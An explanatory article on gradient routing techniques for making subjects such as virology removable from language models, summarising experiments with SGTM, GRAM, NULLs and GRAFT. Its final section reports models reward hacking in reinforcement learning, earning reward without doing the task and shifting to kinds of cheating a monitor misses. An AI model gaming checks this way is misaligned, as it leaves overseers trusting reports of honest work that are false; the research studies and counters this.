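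Cloud and colleagues call this gradient routing. In ordinary training, every example can move every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the example's label. In its simplest form,

change in weight = −(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient)

Training on an example updates a weight as usual if its mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its mask is 0. A negative mask reverses the update. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction, so the mask affects only the updates.

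### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues remove a capability in three steps. They first add new neurons to some of the model's layers. They then train the model from scratch and route the unwanted subject to the new neurons by lowering the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers whenever the text is about that subject. Finally, they ablate the new neurons and train the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

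A test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories had labels, gradient routing had no clear advantage. A model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. After a correction for general damage, gradient routing resisted retraining only about as well as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

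The methods ranked differently when some labels were missing. Every method then treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, and gradient routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. Gradient routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this damage grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text.

They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from the WMDP forget set and by 1.94 on general web text, so the removal became selective only after brief further training on web text. After retraining on two biology examples, a very mild test of relearning, the loss on biology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Leaving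 the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation hardly changed the biology figure, so the removal extended beyond those words.

### Why unlabelled text does less harm

Filtering fails when labels are missing because the unlabelled forest stories stay in the training data. Gradient routing also trains on those stories, so some effect must keep part of what the model learns from them out of the weights that remain after removal. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

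Suppose a model has two weights and its skill at virology is their sum, *c* + *m*, where *c* belongs to the general part and *m* to the removable part. Both start at 0, and virology text stops changing them once the sum reaches 1. Labelled virology text changes only *m*, raising it to 1. Unlabelled virology text that comes later can change both weights, but the model already predicts it correctly, so *c* stays at 0. Deleting *m* then removes the whole skill. If the unlabelled text had come when *m* was only 0.6, the two weights would have shared the remaining 0.4 equally, and deleting *m* would have left a skill of 0.2. Real training mixes labelled and unlabelled text from the start, so some of the skill is likely to end up in the general part.

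The model that Cloud and colleagues steered towards California provides some evidence that absorption extends to related material. They routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream, but after training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

DEMix (Gururangan et al., 2021), a forerunner of gradient routing, lacks this protection. It gives each domain its own MLP, or expert, in every layer, and a text's label determines which expert runs. Deleting an expert approximates a model that never trained on its domain. But an unlabelled virology text runs only through the general expert. In the two-weight model, *m* would be switched off, the prediction would be 0, and *c* would have to learn everything. In the forest experiment, deleting DEMix's forest expert lowered the loss on forest stories whenever any labels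 were missing. The general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories, so it predicted forest stories better than the forest expert did.

Many language models already contain experts of another kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small trained network called a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, which are the experts. Roland and colleagues conclude that such routers do not reliably separate domains, though they cite studies in which a given task relies mostly on a few experts. A subject such as virology may therefore not sit in one expert that could be removed. The router learns whatever division of tokens lowers the loss, and that division need not follow subjects.

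### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved gradient routing with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). SGTM reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Weights that take part in the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
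| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other text | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

The procedure in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less damage. SGTM also masks the weights' gradients directly, whereas the original method masked the signal that one layer passes back to the layer before it. Masking that signal altered what other weights learned and still let some forget text update weights outside the reserved area.

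Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from any Spanish that the filter misses.

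Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but the models are tiny and languages are a favourable case.

Shilov and colleagues also used the bilingual model to look for absorption directly. They ran Spanish and English text through it without masks and measured how strongly each text would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Spanish would mainly change the reserved weights, but it would also change the general weights almost as much as English would, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, and leave that for later work.

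The harder test used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. An automatic classifier assigned each article a topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. Such labels are bound to miss some biology, since an article about a disease or a chemical can contain plenty of it. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science.

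SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, its loss was between those of the two filtered models. The SGTM model therefore kept some of the neighbouring knowledge that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology from articles on those subjects than the weakly filtered model did. General performance fell slightly, equivalent to about 5% of the training compute.

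They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the SGTM model needed roughly two-thirds of that amount to regain its biology performance. That looks much more like learning a subject than recovering suppressed knowledge. Part of SGTM's small lead over the weak filter probably comes from its weaker general performance. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model that had stopped training early and had equally weak general performance, the two recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

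### One module for each subject

SGTM produces two models from one training run, one with the subject and one without. Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each MLP layer has a large core and one small module for each subject, and its output is their sum:

*h*(out) = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*(in)) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*(in)) + … + *mₙEₙ*(*h*(in))

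*E*₁ is the core and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible models from one set of weights.

Training updates different parts of the model depending on the batch of text. On a batch of virology, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a fixed probability, called the auxiliary spread. The core here includes everything outside the modules, such as the attention heads. On a batch of general text, training always updates the core. With another fixed probability, called core robustness, it also turns on and updates one randomly chosen module.

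Each part also has its own optimiser, as in Shilov's work. The usual optimiser, AdamW, updates weights using a running average of past gradients, so a shared optimiser could keep changing a module's weights during a batch that should not change them.

### Measuring loss in units of compute

Roland and colleagues report most of their results as compute ratios. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject throughout training, and fit a curve

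*L*(*s*) = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−α)

where *s* is the number of training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and α are constants. Inverting the curve gives the number of steps the ordinary model needed to reach any given loss. The ratio is then

compute ratio = (steps to reach the tested model's loss) / (steps to reach the ordinary model's final loss)

Suppose *A* = 10, *s*₀ = 0 and α = 0.1, and the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 3.98. A modified model with a loss of 4.27 matches the ordinary model at step 5,000, so its compute ratio is 0.5. A 7% increase in loss therefore corresponds to a 50% reduction in compute. Converting loss to compute makes subjects and model sizes easier to compare, but it can also make a modest drop in ability look large.

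In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models (26 million parameters) on children's stories labelled with 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives compute ratios, averaged over models that keep one of the four topics or none. The last column shows the score on removed topics after fine-tuning on 128 stories from each.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
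|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM and filtering scored almost the same, although filtering needed five training runs and GRAM needed one. The filtered models had never read a story on the removed topics, so a score near their 0.78 indicates complete removal here. Zero was not a realistic target, because children's stories are similar enough that a model can do fairly well on an unfamiliar topic. Entropy maximisation came close to 0.78 before retraining but lost almost all of its effect afterwards.

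DEMix did badly on everything because it has no shared core. Each expert had to learn basic English from only its own stories, and the experts for the four topics had few stories.

In one sample, GRAM continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring sound before dawn. With the module for alien encounters on, it wrote about a small glowing alien in his yard. When the module was off, the story was still coherent, but the boy looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

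The auxiliary spread controls how sharply a topic separates from the rest. When the core never learned from the four topics, the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept topics. When the core always learned from them, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04, because sharing improves the model at everything, including what the developer wants to remove. Retraining in that case brought the removed topics back to 0.97.

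Core robustness works best at an intermediate setting. Without it, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but 0.87 with one module on, because the modules had never run on general text. When a module was on for every general batch, the core came to depend on having one and scored only 0.79 without one. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 with or without a module on.

Roland and colleagues also raised the number of topics with modules from four to twenty while keeping the total amount of text for those topics constant. The values for kept topics stayed at about 0.9, and those for removed topics rose only slightly.

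### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general training data was 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each contributed another 40 million tokens. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers from other fields in the same format, so that a module could not lower the loss just by learning what scientific papers look like.

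GRAM again gave results close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the kept and removed subjects. The relearning test trained the models on the same half a million tokens per subject up to 200 times. The GRAM and filtered models relearned little, while entropy maximisation lost most of its effect.

In the few sentences examined, turning a subject off raised the loss mainly on technical terms such as "fission" and "latency" and hardly at all on ordinary words. Entropy maximisation produced the same pattern even though its effect did not last, so the pattern is not evidence of durable removal.

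The simplest competitor did as well as GRAM in this main test. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. The frozen weights were never trained on virology, so deleting the virology adapter is certain to leave none of it behind. If adapters work as well as GRAM, a developer can make subjects removable without routing gradients. Roland and colleagues point out that the test favoured adapters, because each subject had little text and the models trained on it only once.

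The shape of the module does not seem to matter. In models with 100 million parameters, GRAM worked just as well when its modules were LoRA adapters, and the frozen-model method worked just as well when its adapters were small MLPs.

The two methods differed when modules or adapters for several subjects were combined. With all four GRAM modules active, virology performance was the same as with the virology module alone, even though training had never activated more than one module at a time. Adding four LoRA adapters together made the model worse in every category, much as adding task vectors often does. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM avoids this interference. Training on general text is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the adapters were trained on it too.

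### Missing labels and larger models

In another experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters on data that was half unlabelled. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM switched on every module for it and updated all the weights. With all four subjects removed, the compute ratio on those subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other methods. General performance was only slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99), which can't account for much of the difference.

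This is the strongest evidence for preferring GRAM to simpler methods, because no developer has complete labels for a training set. But Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss unusual cases, such as virology written as a cooking recipe or scattered through a forum thread. A module trained on journal papers may absorb these less well. The 0.60 was also measured before retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage would survive retraining.

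To study scale, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only general knowledge and virology. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell, and so did the ratio after retraining. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while large models also learn details they could learn only from the removed text.

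The retraining result partly reflects the design of the test. Every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens per subject. That was about a fifth of what an unfiltered model of the same size had been trained on for the subject in the smallest case, and about 0.2% in the largest. The same amount of retraining would achieve less in the larger model, whichever method removed the subject.

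The two largest sizes had one training run each, and the GRAM score for virology at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the other scores. Roland and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a change in how they combined gradients from several small batches into one update. The older procedure had mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates, and they had compensated by training the modules on extra text about their subjects. At 5 billion parameters they corrected the procedure but kept the extra text, so the module learned more than they intended.

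Even as the compute ratio falls, larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues note in their own summary of the work. The ratio compares each model with an unfiltered model of the same size, which improves faster. For someone worried about misuse, the absolute level matters more than the ratio, and a large enough model might infer a good deal of virology from general biology.

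These results all measure loss on text, not performance on questions or tasks. No one has tested how instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, affects a GRAM model. The conversations used in that training may touch every subject, so it could teach the core what pretraining had kept out of it. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

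### One removable part for each source

GRAM separates a few broad subjects. At about the same time, Ghosal and colleagues developed a related method for removing what a model learned from any one of a great many sources, described in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). Their models, called NULLs, divide the MLP neurons into a shared backbone, which is meant to learn general capabilities, and a pool of "sink" neurons. For each source, such as an encyclopedia article, a pseudo-random rule uses the source's identifier to select a small set of sink neurons. These neurons are active when the model trains on that source.

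When sources share a pool of neurons, there can be far more sources than neurons. If each source uses 5 neurons from a pool of 100, there are about 75 million possible selections, and two random selections share an average of 0.25 neurons. Because the selection doesn't depend on meaning, two articles about related viruses share no more neurons on average than any other pair.

When the developer switches off one article's neurons, facts that appeared only in that article largely disappear. Unlearning methods applied after training, such as gradient ascent, damaged those facts and facts shared with other articles at similar rates. Removing articles this way is better suited to withdrawing a publisher's work than to removing a capability such as virology, because a capability draws on thousands of sources and the backbone is supposed to learn what they have in common. Roland and colleagues draw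 a similar contrast, noting that GRAM limits how much the shared weights can learn from the unwanted text.

### A disposable adapter for reward hacking

Gradient routing can also separate habits, including those a model learns late in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, an automatic check rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the check is imperfect, the model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

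Developers often use a monitor to flag such answers and reduce their reward. This discourages the cheating that the monitor detects, but any kind it misses still earns full reward, which makes it the better strategy. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights learn. Its method, GRAFT, adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to discard.

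| Answer | Adapters in use | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as cheating | Both | Disposable adapter only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Kept adapter only | Kept adapter only |

Doubling the update strength on flagged answers compensates for the adapter that does not learn from them. Otherwise, these answers would produce smaller updates than others, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty. The anchor tasks are problems on which cheating is impossible, and they train the kept adapter to work alone.

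The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which several kinds of cheating earned full reward. The monitor caught every instance of one kind and none of the others.

| Model | Answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, one removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters in place | up to 38% |
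| GRAFT, disposable adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model learned another kind instead. A developer who relied on that monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. GRAFT nearly eliminated cheating of every kind and improved the model's success rate by about 16 percentage points on a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible. The 22% in the third row comes from the control without routing, and it shows that removing just any adapter does not have the same effect.

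This experiment is weaker evidence about absorption than it may appear, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during GRAFT training. Ward and colleagues explain that the model had already learned the detected kind, which still earned full reward, so it would have gained little by switching to another. The disposable adapter therefore had hardly any unflagged cheating to absorb.

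Better evidence on that point comes from six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In some tasks, the model kept producing unflagged cheating throughout training, yet removing the disposable adapter still suppressed it. Ward and colleagues consider two explanations. The disposable adapter may already make such answers likely, leaving the kept adapter little to learn, as in the two-weight model and in preventative steering. Or the update may go mostly to the disposable adapter because that adapter already contains the relevant features. Shilov and colleagues looked for this second effect using gradients. Ward and colleagues made similar measurements in the toy tasks but did not find a strong separation.

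The disposable adapter had learned to cheat on more than the puzzle. On programming problems that Ward and colleagues had not used for cheating, the model with both adapters cheated on 40% of answers, compared with 11.5% for the original model and 9.9% with the disposable adapter removed. But when they changed the form of the prompts more substantially, the extra cheating vanished in four of five cases. In those four, removing the adapter lowered success by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter must also have contained some useful skill.

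Anchor training mattered in only some experiments. Without it, the kept adapter never runs alone until the developer deletes its partner. In two of the six toy tasks, leaving it out reduced success to nearly zero, and in a third the model became worse than before training. For Qwen3-8B, leaving it out made no significant difference to success or cheating, though Ward and colleagues suspect that it would in a longer run. In practice, it may be hard to find anchor tasks that are certain to be free of loopholes. In the toy experiments, using the original tasks with a penalty for flagged answers also worked.

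Ward and colleagues then applied the method to Qwen3-32B, training it on recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. They tested each trained model on 99 new tasks, with and without an explicit instruction to cheat.

With that instruction, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the tasks. The untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings each cheated on about 30%, and the control without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction, most of the models, including the control, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks. The control also solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model in that setting. Each method had only one training run, so the smaller differences mean little.

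The drop from 30% to zero goes beyond removing what the training added, because the untrained model already cheated when asked. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring an explicit instruction may itself be undesirable. They did not test whether the model also became less likely to follow other unusual instructions, which would be a form of leakage.

GRAFT also can't help when the model cheats so consistently that it never produces an honest answer for the kept adapter to learn from, as happened in a harder version of one toy task. A penalty did slightly better there because it changed which answers the model tried. In an easier case, where only half of the arithmetic puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. It needs no extra weights, because it uses a prompt that encourages the unwanted behaviour during training and is left out afterwards.
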